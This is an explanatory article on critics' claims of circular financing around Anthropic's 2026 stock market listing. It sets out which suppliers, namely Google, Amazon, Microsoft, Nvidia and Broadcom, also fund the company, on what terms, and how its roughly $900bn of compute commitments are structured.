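# The circular financing critique of AI labs and Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing

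## What is circular financing, and what did critics say about Anthropic's listing?

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that then buys from the supplier. In the AI industry, the suppliers are mostly chip makers such as Nvidia and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the customers are the laboratories that build AI models. Since 2025, critics have argued that so much money moves among these few companies that nobody can tell how strong the demand for AI is. In October 2026, they applied the argument to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

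Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*). It sells its models mainly to businesses. Its largest cost is compute, meaning the chips, servers and power used to train and run AI models. In 2025 it spent $7.33bn on computing and infrastructure and took in about $4.6bn of revenue, so it needed outside money to cover part of that spending, even before paying salaries.

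Long construction times make the gap harder to manage. Amodei told a New York Times conference in December 2025 that data centers take one to two years to build, so a lab has to order its 2027 compute long before it knows what customers will pay in 2027. It loses customers to competitors if it orders too little and risks bankruptcy if it orders too much. A supplier with cash to invest and computing capacity to sell is an obvious source of funding to close the gap.

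A stock market listing, or initial public offering (IPO), is a company's first sale of shares to the public. It raises cash and replaces private estimates of the company's worth with a market price. Before the sale, a US company must file a disclosure document called a prospectus (Form S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC does not vouch for the contents, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged whether the document is accurate.

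Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its listing filing. Reuters reviewed a leaked copy in late September. Anthropic (2026) filed the public version on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Critics of the company's finances in early October were therefore relying on press reports of the leaked draft.

### Green's loop

On 9 October 2026, the South African trade site IT-Online published *Anthropic's $2trn IPO puts AI's circular money machine on trial* (Gibson, 2026). It reports comments on the coming listing by Nigel Green, chief executive of the wealth adviser deVere Group. Green first described a general pattern in which Nvidia invests in AI developers, the developers spend the money on Nvidia chips and computing power, and Nvidia books the spending as revenue.

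He gave the example of Nvidia, SpaceX and Anthropic. Nvidia holds a stake of nearly $21bn in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also runs AI data centers. SpaceX uses only Nvidia hardware in those data centers and was reportedly trying to raise $40bn, mostly through bonds, to buy more. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, which books the rent as AI revenue. Anthropic then comes to the stock market with a valuation that he said was "partly built on the growth those same arrangements generate."

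Green called some of the demand "genuine and powerful" but said that nobody can yet answer with confidence how much of it is "the same dollars doing laps." He offered no estimate of his own.

Green added that capital spending at the five largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) was about to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, and that borrowing covered 32% of that spending by mid-2026, up from 9% in fiscal 2024. He also cited a Bank of England warning about "circular arrangements" in AI finance and recalled the telecom suppliers that lent heavily to their own customers around 2000.

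Green finally turned to ordinary savers. Index funds buy whatever shares make up a market index, so a very large new listing ends up in those funds and in pension schemes without savers choosing it. He said that if the loop slows, the loss will fall on "everyone who came in at the top", not on the early backers who have already sold.

In Green's SpaceX example, Anthropic pays rent to SpaceX, but SpaceX does not appear as an investor in Anthropic. Nvidia's money goes to SpaceX and returns to Nvidia, while Anthropic's rent enters that loop from outside. For the money to circulate through Anthropic, one of its suppliers would also have to fund it, and Green named no such company. The public prospectus soon described several of these supplier-investors, which sell compute to Anthropic and hold its shares or debt. The documents therefore support a tighter loop than the one Green described.

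As evidence the comment is fairly weak. It is the opinion of an adviser whose firm sells financial advice to savers, it contains no calculation of how much demand is circular, and Green made it 17 days before the public filing. His main figures are best read as claims that came to him at second hand:

- Anthropic had $4.6bn of revenue in 2025. This matches what Reuters found in the leaked draft, which put growth over 2024 at about twelvefold.
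- Anthropic made a net loss of $42bn in 2025. The figure is in the draft too, but Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, relayed Reuters' finding that about $34bn of it was an accounting charge. The operating loss was $8.06bn.
- Anthropic has signed up to spend $518bn on infrastructure. According to Dina's summary, the draft had "at least" this sum, spread over a decade and six partners, and Anthropic could get out of roughly a fifth of it.
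- Up to $84.5bn of that total goes to SpaceX through 2029. The ceiling had risen to $120.5bn by the time of the public filing, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, a close reading of the prospectus.
- The listing could value Anthropic at up to $2tn. This was a market expectation. In November the company set a price range that implied at most $1.4tn.

The $42bn loss deserves a second look, because Green used it to show a gulf between Anthropic's ambition and its accounts. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When the shares become more valuable, so does the noteholders' right to them, and the company has to record the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves. Most of the $42bn therefore reflects Anthropic's rising valuation. It says very little about the cost of running the business. (Green accepted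 the point later that month about a still larger loss, $80.7bn for the first half of 2026, calling most of it "paper.")

He also quoted the research firm New Constructs, which estimated that the company was worth about $150bn. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) gives the figure as $144bn.

### The argument, step by step

Green left some of the links unstated. Written out with Anthropic at the center, the argument has five steps.

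1. Suppliers fund the lab. This is a matter of fact. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all own Anthropic shares, according to Zinner. Broadcom, which supplies chips, finances Anthropic's rent on them through notes of up to $42bn, as Rijo (2026) found in the filing's exhibits and described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic itself states on the cover of the prospectus that the holders of its non-voting shares are "primarily strategic business partners."

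2. The lab buys from its suppliers. This is also a fact. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum commitments, which are amounts a buyer owes by contract whether or not it uses the capacity. But the claim that Anthropic pays *with the suppliers' money* is an inference. Cash from investors and cash from customers sit in the same accounts, and nobody can tag the dollars.

3. The suppliers book sales. They do, as they deliver the capacity. Until then the contract counts as backlog, meaning sales that a supplier has under contract but has not yet delivered. It takes an inference to say how many of these sales would have vanished without the funding.

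4. The sales lift valuations. This is an inference, and it runs two valuations together. A supplier's sales to Anthropic bear on the *supplier's* share price. Anthropic's own valuation depends on what its customers pay and what investors expect them to pay later.

5. Higher valuations bring in more funding. Investors did put money into Anthropic at rising prices, and the listing was one more round of that, so the sequence is a fact. That they did so *because* the loop had pushed the prices up is an inference. Some of the suppliers' funding has other triggers anyway: Zinner found that further money from Google depends partly on revenue targets, and further money from Amazon on milestones for compute capacity.

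The critique depends mostly on the fourth step, but revenue growth could also explain the rise in valuation that this step describes. *Anthropic considers IPO despite warnings that excess liquidity is blowing a bubble* (Edwards, 2025) reported that Anthropic was in talks at a valuation of $300bn in December 2025. By May 2026 the estimate was $965bn. Over roughly the same period, its half-year revenue grew from about $1.2bn (first half of 2025) to $16.3bn (first half of 2026). A company whose sales grow more than thirteenfold in a year would attract a higher price even without any effect from its suppliers' accounts.

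Anthropic could probably earn that revenue only because it had compute that suppliers helped it get, as a defender of the loop argument can point out. If so, the arrangement has provided a real service to customers, as investment normally does, and calling it "circular" no longer identifies anything wrong with it.

The loop becomes a problem for investors only if two further premises hold: Anthropic would have bought much less compute without its suppliers' money, and investors mistake those purchases for independent demand and overpay. The second premise became somewhat less plausible on 26 October, when the prospectus brought together the suppliers' stakes, loans and contracts in a single public document, though investors can still misjudge that information.

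### Four things "circular" can mean

People on both sides use "circular" to mean at least four different things, only one of which is inherently dishonest. To see the differences, suppose that Northgate, a fictional cloud company, sells $10bn of compute to Lumen, a fictional AI lab.

Round-tripping means paired payments with no real business purpose, made to inflate reported sales. For example, Northgate buys $10bn of Lumen's shares, and the same week Lumen pays Northgate $10bn for compute that it does not want and never uses. Both companies end up with the cash they started with, but Northgate reports $10bn of sales at almost no cost, even though no outside customer has paid anything. This is fraud if the purpose was to mislead Northgate's shareholders.

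Vendor financing is a seller's loan to, or investment in, a buyer that helps the buyer pay for the seller's goods. Car makers do this when they lend to car buyers. Here Northgate lends Lumen the $10bn, and Lumen spends it renting compute that costs Northgate $6bn to provide. Lumen uses the compute to serve paying customers. If business goes well, Lumen repays $11bn with interest and Northgate ends up $5bn ahead. If customers stay away and Lumen can repay only $4bn, Northgate loses $2bn. In either case, Northgate reports the same $10bn of sales at the outset. Nothing in this is deceptive, but the value of those sales depends on how much of the loan is repaid, so a reader who sees the sales without the loan will think Northgate safer than it is.

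Cross-ownership means that companies hold stakes in companies they trade with. Suppose Northgate sells compute to Lumen and owns 10% of it, a stake worth $10bn at Lumen's $100bn valuation. Lumen pays for all the compute with money from its customers, so Northgate has not funded the purchase and the sale is as sound as any other. But Northgate depends on Lumen both as a customer and as an investment. If Lumen's customers leave and its valuation halves, Northgate loses $5bn on its shares at the same time as it loses the orders.

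*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counted eighteen ties between Anthropic and the companies that supply it, invest in it or host its capacity. Google's shareholding and its cloud contract counted as two ties. Anthropic and its partner named each other in their filings for only four of the eighteen.

The last meaning is a feedback loop in which investors' beliefs about demand raise a company's valuation, and the higher valuation makes it easier to raise money. No money needs to pass from Northgate to Lumen. Lumen announces its $10bn order, and investors take it as a sign of booming demand and mark Lumen up from $100bn to $150bn. Lumen then sells $10bn of new shares to outsiders, giving up 6.25% of the enlarged company ($10bn out of $160bn) instead of the roughly 9.1% it would have given up at the old valuation ($10bn out of $110bn). It spends the proceeds on more compute from Northgate,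 whose 10% stake in Lumen had gained $5bn on paper before the new shares were issued. If investors were right about demand, Lumen is just a growing company raising money on good terms. If they were wrong, each round of funding makes the next mistake easier to fund, until the price falls and Lumen struggles to raise the next $10bn.

The transactions Green described have a business purpose, because SpaceX builds data centers and Anthropic rents them. His image of dollars doing laps suggests round-tripping, but his facts do not, and he accused nobody of fraud. He described vendor financing and cross-ownership between Nvidia and SpaceX, while his claim about Anthropic's listing concerns valuation feedback. Settling the vendor financing charge requires knowing who ultimately pays for the compute, and settling the valuation feedback charge requires knowing what investors believed and whether they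 were right.

### Other critics and defenders

Few serious critics have alleged fraud. In a widely shared article in November 2025, Shanaka Anslem Perera claimed that the AI industry was running a $610bn circular-financing fraud. Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI boom, dismissed the claim in *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*, pointing out that Perera attributed statements about Nvidia to a chip distributor that had made none. Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, came closer to alleging fraud. He bought options that would gain if Nvidia's shares fell and wrote of "suspicious revenue recognition," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia Rebuts Claims the Ghost of Enron Haunts Its AI Surge* (2025).

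Nvidia replied in a memo to Wall Street analysts that its strategic investments are a small fraction of its revenue and that AI startups raise most of their capital from outside investors, The American Bazaar reported. Burry stood by his analysis but narrowed it: "I am not claiming Nvidia is Enron. It is clearly Cisco." Enron committed accounting fraud, while Cisco sold real network equipment to customers who turned out to have bought too much, and its shares crashed in 2000.

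Most critics have vendor financing in mind. Jim Chanos, a short seller who spotted Enron's irregularities, called Nvidia's customer financing "Lucent 2.0," after a telecom equipment maker that lent to its buyers. He worried that AI ventures were borrowing off balance sheet to buy chips, which would become dangerous if growth stalled. That same month, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Investments Add to Fears About Circular AI Deals* (2025) extended the circular financing label to Anthropic, describing the company as starting to follow OpenAI's playbook.

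The investor David Cahn is less alarmed by such deals in *Circular Deals & Supply Chain Dynamics*. He argues that chip companies that invest in their customers are in effect cutting prices to stimulate demand. On this view, a supplier that invests $1bn in a lab and sells it $10bn of chips has given a discount of roughly 10% and received shares in return. The trouble is that the supplier reports the full price as sales and the discount as an investment. Rolfes, a Morningstar analyst, similarly said in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that the hyperscalers are "essentially financing their customer" and benefit because the customer keeps funding their business.

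Nvidia's defense had changed somewhat by the summer of 2026. On its August earnings call, the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, said that its financing arrangements secure the supply of infrastructure and do not finance demand, as Benzinga (2026) reported. Burry answered within two days by pointing to Nvidia's quarterly filing and its guarantee for an OpenAI data center, which Benzinga's *Michael Burry Points to Nvidia's $105B OpenAI Guarantee* (2026) put at $105bn. The distinction between supply and demand is hard to maintain for such a guarantee, because if a customer can get its data center only when the chip supplier guarantees payment, the supplier has helped to create the order.

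In December 2025, Amodei defended circular deals in principle. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reports that he conceded Anthropic had made some, though "not at the same scale as some other players." He explained that a vendor invests upfront and the lab pays its share as revenue grows. But he warned against "stacking" such deals until a lab needs, say, $200bn a year by 2027 or 2028 to meet its obligations. He was plainly talking about OpenAI, though he didn't name it. Ten months later, the leaked draft showed $518bn of commitments, and critics could apply the same test to Anthropic.

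The strongest reply on Anthropic's behalf came two days after the public filing, in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He calculated that the company had raised $141bn and still had $131bn on hand, and that its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive by $3.9bn. If so, the claim that AI labs take suppliers' money and promptly hand it back does not fit Anthropic in 2026 very well, since most of the money was still in the bank. It may fit earlier years better. Mowshowitz also put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800bn, well above Green's figure, so the cash on hand, though large relative to past spending, would cover only a small part of them.

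Other critics were more concerned with who would hold the shares than with where the money came from. Scherer (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street*, argued that a successful listing might prop up AI stocks but leave ordinary people more exposed to a crash. Blakeley (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and the Danger to All of Us*, objected that the company, its founders and its bankers were sure to make money while everyone else carried the risk.

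Green had moved in this direction himself in a second comment, *Anthropic's $2tn IPO asks the public to carry the risk* (2026), written after the prospectus became public. Gibson (2026) also reported this comment, in *Anthropic IPO slammed as ‘nuts’ by financial advisor*. Green repeated his warning about index funds and pensions and emphasized the size of the spending commitments, but in Gibson's report he no longer mentioned the loop. He now objected that Anthropic's revenue growth "has to stay astonishing for years" to cover what it has promised to pay. Public shareholders would bear that risk even if all the money for compute came from Anthropic's customers.

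## Which of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it, and on what terms?

At least five of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom all supply it with chips or computing capacity, directly or through other firms, and all have invested in it or promised it money. Green's first comment did not name any supplier that funds Anthropic.

Anthropic published five financing agreements with Google, Amazon and Broadcom as exhibits to its prospectus, but it blacked out many of the numbers. Rijo lists Google's revenue targets, the amounts of capacity Amazon requires and several conversion prices among the redactions. Outsiders can therefore see what kind of conditions each partner set, but not how hard the conditions are to meet.

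### Google

Google bought about $10.0bn of Anthropic's non-voting preferred shares under a March 2026 agreement, as Zinner found in the prospectus. Preferred shares usually carry a claim on a company's assets ahead of ordinary shares. The agreement also lets Anthropic request up to $20bn more through December 2030, though it had drawn none of this by 30 June.

To draw the conditional funding from Google, Anthropic has to reach revenue targets, measured over the preceding twelve months, and satisfy conditions under certain compute agreements with third parties. Anthropic says it has exceeded the revenue targets in the past. If it misses them, Google can defer the funding that depends on them.

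The revenue test somewhat weakens the charge that Google simply gives Anthropic money to spend on Google's cloud, because Anthropic has to make sales before it can draw the money. The test also makes the money less dependable. If Anthropic's revenue stalled, Google could withhold its contribution when Anthropic most needed help paying for capacity it had ordered years earlier.

Earlier reports gave a larger sum. Fortune (2026) wrote in June that Google had committed up to $40bn, with $10bn paid immediately and $30bn dependent on milestones. Rijo's summary of the exhibits also gives $30bn. The $10bn gap between this figure and Zinner's equals the value of the shares that Google may buy alongside the listing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026), any such purchase would reduce what Anthropic can draw later. The option may explain the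 gap, but this is a guess.

### Amazon

Amazon lent Anthropic $8.0bn through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites Amazon's quarterly report for this figure. Some of the notes have since converted into non-voting preferred shares. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to buy about $5.0bn of the same preferred shares that Google had bought, and to provide more money in $5bn installments. Anthropic receives each installment after meeting a milestone for compute capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon.

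Sources differ on the size of this facility. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction of the filing from public records, gives up to $20bn, while Zinner found up to $15bn in the prospectus. Amazon's reports suggest that both are right. Amazon bought $10bn of preferred shares in the second quarter of 2026, twice the initial purchase, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* found $15.0bn left on the facility in the quarterly report of 31 July. These figures are consistent if Anthropic had already passed one milestone and drawn the first $5bn of the original $20bn. The $10bn of shares and $8bn of notes also add up to the $18bn total that EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) took from the same report.

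The facility expires 30 months after a "liquidity event." If the November 2026 listing counts as one, Anthropic has until May 2029 to meet the remaining milestones.

Amazon still holds $6.2bn of the older notes, on which Anthropic pays no interest. These were supposed to become shares too, but converting them would have taken Amazon's stake above a 12% limit in its contract. They remain debt, and Anthropic has to repay the principal when they mature.

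Amazon can choose to get this money back in cash or by *set-off*, which means subtracting the debt from what Amazon owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. Suppose that $1bn of the notes falls due when Amazon owes Anthropic $1.4bn for using Claude. With set-off, Amazon would pay Anthropic $400m and the $1bn debt would be cleared, instead of each company paying the other in full.

As long as both companies pay their bills, Anthropic is $400m better off either way. The choice matters if Anthropic runs short of cash, because an ordinary lender would then have to seek repayment alongside the other creditors, while Amazon could keep any money it had not yet paid out.

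Set-off also means that Anthropic receives less cash than it records in sales. In the example, Anthropic earns $1.4bn from Amazon but receives only $400m, because Amazon in effect paid the other $1bn years earlier, when it made the loan. This is one of the more literally circular terms in the contracts, though the $1bn is modest next to the minimum of $110.0bn Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon.

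### Shares without votes

Amazon and Google get a share of Anthropic's gains but almost no say in how it is run. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic describes two classes of ordinary share that differ only in voting and conversion rights. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no vote except where the law requires it. When either company sells a Class N share to an unaffiliated buyer, it generally becomes a Class A share, so the suppliers can sell to the public without offering a nonvoting share.

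Even with votes, the suppliers would have little power. A company that the co-founders control holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so on those matters it could outvote even a supplier with 15%. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects a majority of the board.

Newsquawk notes that non-voting preferred stock has historically kept such investments outside formal merger review, though they have still drawn the attention of antitrust authorities in several countries.

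The contracts also cap Amazon's ownership of Anthropic at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Zinner found that each investor can waive its own cap, although Fortune described Google's as a hard cap. A supplier that reaches its cap can still invest under these agreements, but the additional money stays in Anthropic as an interest-free note.

Google could reach its 14.99% cap fairly soon. Court documents put its stake at roughly 14%, which Fortune valued at about $135bn when Anthropic was worth $965bn. At that valuation, Google could buy about $11bn of new shares before reaching the cap. If Anthropic drew the full $20bn, the other $9bn or so would remain a loan unless Google waived the cap. The loan would be interest-free, but Anthropic would have to repay it, unlike money from a share sale. The calculation is rough because share sales to other investors may have diluted Google's stake.

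### Microsoft and Nvidia

In November 2025, Microsoft pledged to invest up to $5bn in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10bn. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to buy $30bn of computing capacity from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Far less is public about the conditions on these investments, because the five published financing agreements are all with Amazon, Google and Broadcom.

Nvidia supplies Anthropic indirectly, by selling chips to cloud companies, which rent them to Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, counted up to about $206bn of Anthropic's capacity deals that rely on Nvidia's processors.

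This pledge adds the link missing from Green's example, so money can now travel in a full circle. Nvidia invests in Anthropic, Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, and SpaceX buys Nvidia's chips to provide it. But even if Nvidia paid the full $10bn and Anthropic spent all of it at SpaceX, it would cover only about a twelfth of the $120.5bn that Anthropic may spend there.

Across Anthropic's funding as a whole, too, suppliers have been major investors, but other investors have probably put in more. Amazon's $18bn, Google's $10bn and the full pledges from Microsoft and Nvidia come to $43bn, about 30% of the $141bn that Mowshowitz calculated Anthropic had raised. The $43bn leaves out Google's investments before 2026, so the true share is somewhat higher if the pledges were paid in full.

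### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom has offered the clearest example of vendor financing among the five. The company designs custom AI chips and has worked with Google on several generations of the tensor processing unit (TPU), Google's alternative to Nvidia's processors. An Anthropic subsidiary is to lease equipment from Broadcom for a quarterly fee. Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Anthropic can cover up to $42bn of those fees with notes, which are promises to pay Broadcom later.

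Anthropic can use the facility only to pay rent to Broadcom. Rijo found that the agreement forbids any payout in cash, so the notes cannot fund salaries, research or another supplier's chips.

The Reuters story KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* gives a sense of scale. It reported from the leaked draft that Anthropic had committed $125.2bn to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, about a third of which the notes could finance. Spread evenly over twenty quarters, the rent would average about $6.3bn a quarter. Anthropic could pay $2.1bn of that in notes and would need $4.2bn in cash. (By the time of the public filing, Broadcom's equipment leases had reached $161.2bn, so the notes would cover closer to a quarter.)

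The interest is not due in cash either. Notes that Anthropic issues in normal conditions carry 9% a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt in quarterly steps of 2.25%. On a $1bn note, the first quarter adds $22.5m. The second adds about $23.0m, because the first quarter's interest now earns interest too. After five years, or twenty quarters, Anthropic owes:

$1bn × (1 + 0.09/4)^20 ≈ $1.56bn

The rate rises to 13% for notes issued during a "Breach Period" under the agreement. At that rate, $1bn grows to about $1.90bn over the same five years.

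If Anthropic issued $2.1bn of 9% notes at the end of every quarter and repaid none of them, it would owe about $52bn after five years, including about $10bn of interest. It might never pay all of that in cash, since the notes can convert into Anthropic shares. Conversion would leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

Reuters also reported that Broadcom may designate a financing partner for the arrangement, which could bring in an outside lender. Anthropic did not expect to sell any of the notes before completing its listing.

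At 9%, the facility looks expensive beside Amazon's interest-free notes. Anthropic has $131bn on hand and would probably use the facility only if cheaper money ran out, so it seems to be a reserve, though one that may be unavailable when Anthropic most needs it. Anthropic warned in its filing that certain payment or performance defaults could make a large part of the lease payments due immediately and also limit its use of the facility's notes to cover them. Broadcom also holds some security for the credit it is offering, because Anthropic placed cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026 and may have to add to it.

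### Broadcom's backing for other lenders

Broadcom also helps Anthropic lease chips by promising to protect some of the lenders who finance them against a loss. A separate company borrows from these banks and funds, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic.

In one such deal, investors led by Apollo-managed funds committed $34.5bn to finance more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years. According to the research group Epoch AI, Broadcom backs $30bn of that debt, which lowered the interest rate on that portion. Epoch AI takes the other $4.5bn, which Broadcom does not back, as evidence that some investors will accept Anthropic's own credit risk.

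Semafor, however, which put the smaller portion at $4.6bn, reported that some potential lenders had passed on the deal because Anthropic resisted giving them a detailed look at its finances. Their refusal, which came before the prospectus was public, shows more about Anthropic's disclosure at the time than about its ability to pay.

A larger deal followed on 26 October, the day of the public filing. *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), a Broadcom press release, describes a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Broadcom provides "residual value support" equal to the first-lien debt, the portion that lenders can recover first if the borrower fails. Such support generally protects lenders if used equipment turns out to be worth less than they assumed.

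Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said that the deal "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth." The first-lien portion does not fully support that claim, because Broadcom had to stand behind it. The second-lien debt, whose committed portion comes from Blackstone alone, and the $4.5bn in the earlier deal are better evidence of what lenders think of Anthropic.

### The case for supplier finance

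The business case for these arrangements starts from Amodei's point that a lab has to order compute long before it knows how much it will need. Anthropic (2026) gave a similar reason in April, when it announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027. It said the capacity would help it serve "extraordinary demand from customers" and called its approach to infrastructure "disciplined."

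Someone has to bear the risk that the demand does not arrive. If Anthropic bore all of it, it would have to order less or keep a lot of idle cash. A supplier has some advantages over an ordinary lender in taking part of the risk. It knows what the hardware costs to make and what it might be worth to another customer, and it earns a profit on the sale. Owning shares or notes also gives it a reason to deliver on time, since a delay that hurts Anthropic would reduce the value of its investment.

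Broadcom has acknowledged its own risk, stating that Anthropic's use of the capacity is "dependent on Anthropic’s continued commercial success," as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. The statement suggests that Broadcom does not expect to be paid regardless of how Anthropic performs.

Having several supplier-investors may also protect Anthropic from any one of them. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and manages them as "a single, fungible pool." If it can move work from one supplier's chips to another's, no single financier can easily dictate terms. But some of the published financing ties Anthropic more closely to one supplier, especially Broadcom's credit, which can be used only for Broadcom's rent. Anthropic warned of "potential conflicts of interest" in Broadcom's double role as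 supplier and financing partner, and said that Broadcom's decisions on pricing and hardware could affect Anthropic's access to compute.

Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was committing a massive amount of its balance sheet and that Broadcom was "having to follow suit." In his account, Broadcom offers credit because Nvidia, its main rival, does. This competition for orders can get Anthropic easier terms, but it can also push suppliers to lend more than they would if they judged the risk calmly. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co saw "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough revenue to support all this financing.

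The suppliers have taken a real risk with the money they have already paid in, but they share less of the risk than the headline sums suggest because they have ways to hold back the rest if Anthropic gets into trouble. As of the public filing, Anthropic could still call on up to $20bn from Google, $15bn from Amazon and $42bn from Broadcom, or $77bn altogether, all of it subject to conditions. Google can delay its money if revenue disappoints, Amazon's depends on capacity milestones, and a default could restrict Broadcom's notes.

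### Does milestone funding reward buying?

A more specific objection to Amazon's terms is that if reaching a capacity milestone releases $5bn, Anthropic has a reason to take on more capacity than its customers need. Amazon would record the resulting sales, and investors could mistake them for a sign of demand.

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, published a report on earlier partnerships of this kind between cloud companies and AI developers. It covered Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. The staff found that developers had committed to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud services. They were concerned that these partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch providers and could limit rivals' access to computing resources. The staff did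 not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

In the deals that the FTC staff described, the developer received money first and had to spend much of it with the investor. Under Amazon's 2026 facility, the capacity comes first and the money follows. This protects Amazon better, because it does not have to fund a data center program that has fallen behind. It also means that extra capacity can trigger funding, which worries critics of circular financing.

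The strength of the incentive depends on what counts toward a milestone. Suppose Anthropic is $1bn of capacity short of the next one. If new orders count, it could place a $1bn order it does not need and gain access to $5bn. If only delivered capacity counts, and Anthropic ordered that capacity long ago, the milestone merely makes the money arrive at about the same time as the bills. Rijo describes the funding as depending on how many chips arrive, which fits the second possibility better.

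Anthropic gives Amazon shares in return for the $5bn, or owes the money as a note if Amazon has reached its cap. If the share price is fair, passing a milestone therefore benefits Anthropic only by giving it a ready buyer. Anthropic holds $131bn and can sell shares to the public, so a ready buyer is worth very little to it, and certainly not enough to justify buying $1bn of compute it doesn't want.

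A ready buyer for $5bn of shares could become very valuable if Anthropic had spent most of its cash and other investors had lost confidence. But weak demand would be a likely cause of such a cash shortage. In that case Google could defer its money, and Anthropic might have little to fall back on except Amazon's facility and expensive notes from Broadcom. To use Amazon's facility, Anthropic would have to take on more computing capacity when it already had more than its customers needed.

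## What has Anthropic promised to pay for computing, and can it cancel?

Anthropic has promised to pay about $900bn for computing and related infrastructure, with payments running to 2045. It cannot easily cancel most of that spending. But a substantial part depends on suppliers delivering capacity they have yet to build or finance, and either side can end the SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

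### How $518bn became $900bn

The $518bn that Green cited from the leaked draft covered a decade of spending with six partners. The public filing of 26 October described many of the contracts but left the totals in its table of commitments blank, so reporters calculated their own, and two Fortune articles published that day gave very different figures. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) took its figure from the filing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted at least $475bn of cloud purchases, or as much as $750bn with chip leases included.

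On 2 November, Anthropic disclosed the total it had previously left blank, $895.4bn. This covers purchase commitments and leases signed both before and after 30 September, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It includes leases on facilities that are not yet running (Radar Digital, 2026, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*). By 30 June, Anthropic had already signed $321.4bn of leases that had not started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Some of its power deals last 20 years, which helps explain why the payments extend so far into the future.

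The $895.4bn figure is therefore broader than the $518bn figure and covers about twice as many years. Anthropic had also promised more in the meantime. Increases in the SpaceX and Broadcom contracts alone added $72bn.

The amendment of 10 November raised the total again, to $900.9bn. Of this, $70.7bn is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6bn before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is therefore due in 2031 or later. Later payments are less of a burden because money set aside for them can earn interest. At 5% interest, Anthropic could cover a dollar due in 14 years by setting aside about 51 cents today.

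### The bill by supplier

The minimums for the three big clouds in the table below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which cites the 2 November amendment. Google's minimum had risen from $114.5bn a week earlier. Cape Fear Advisors found the same figures for Google and Amazon in the 10 November amendment. All the amounts predate Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November.

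For the smaller suppliers, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the Nscale contract, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the Lambda figure from the 2 November amendment. Akamai disclosed its own contract, but Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Main terms | Finances Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
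| Broadcom | $161.2bn | About five years per chip lease | Default can make much of the rent due at once | Yes, through notes |
| Google | At least $121.3bn | To July 2033 | Owed regardless of use | Yes |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | No disclosed stake |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | To April 2036 | Owed regardless of use | Yes |
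| Nscale | $45bn | Six years | Nscale must make its best efforts to obtain financing | No disclosed stake |
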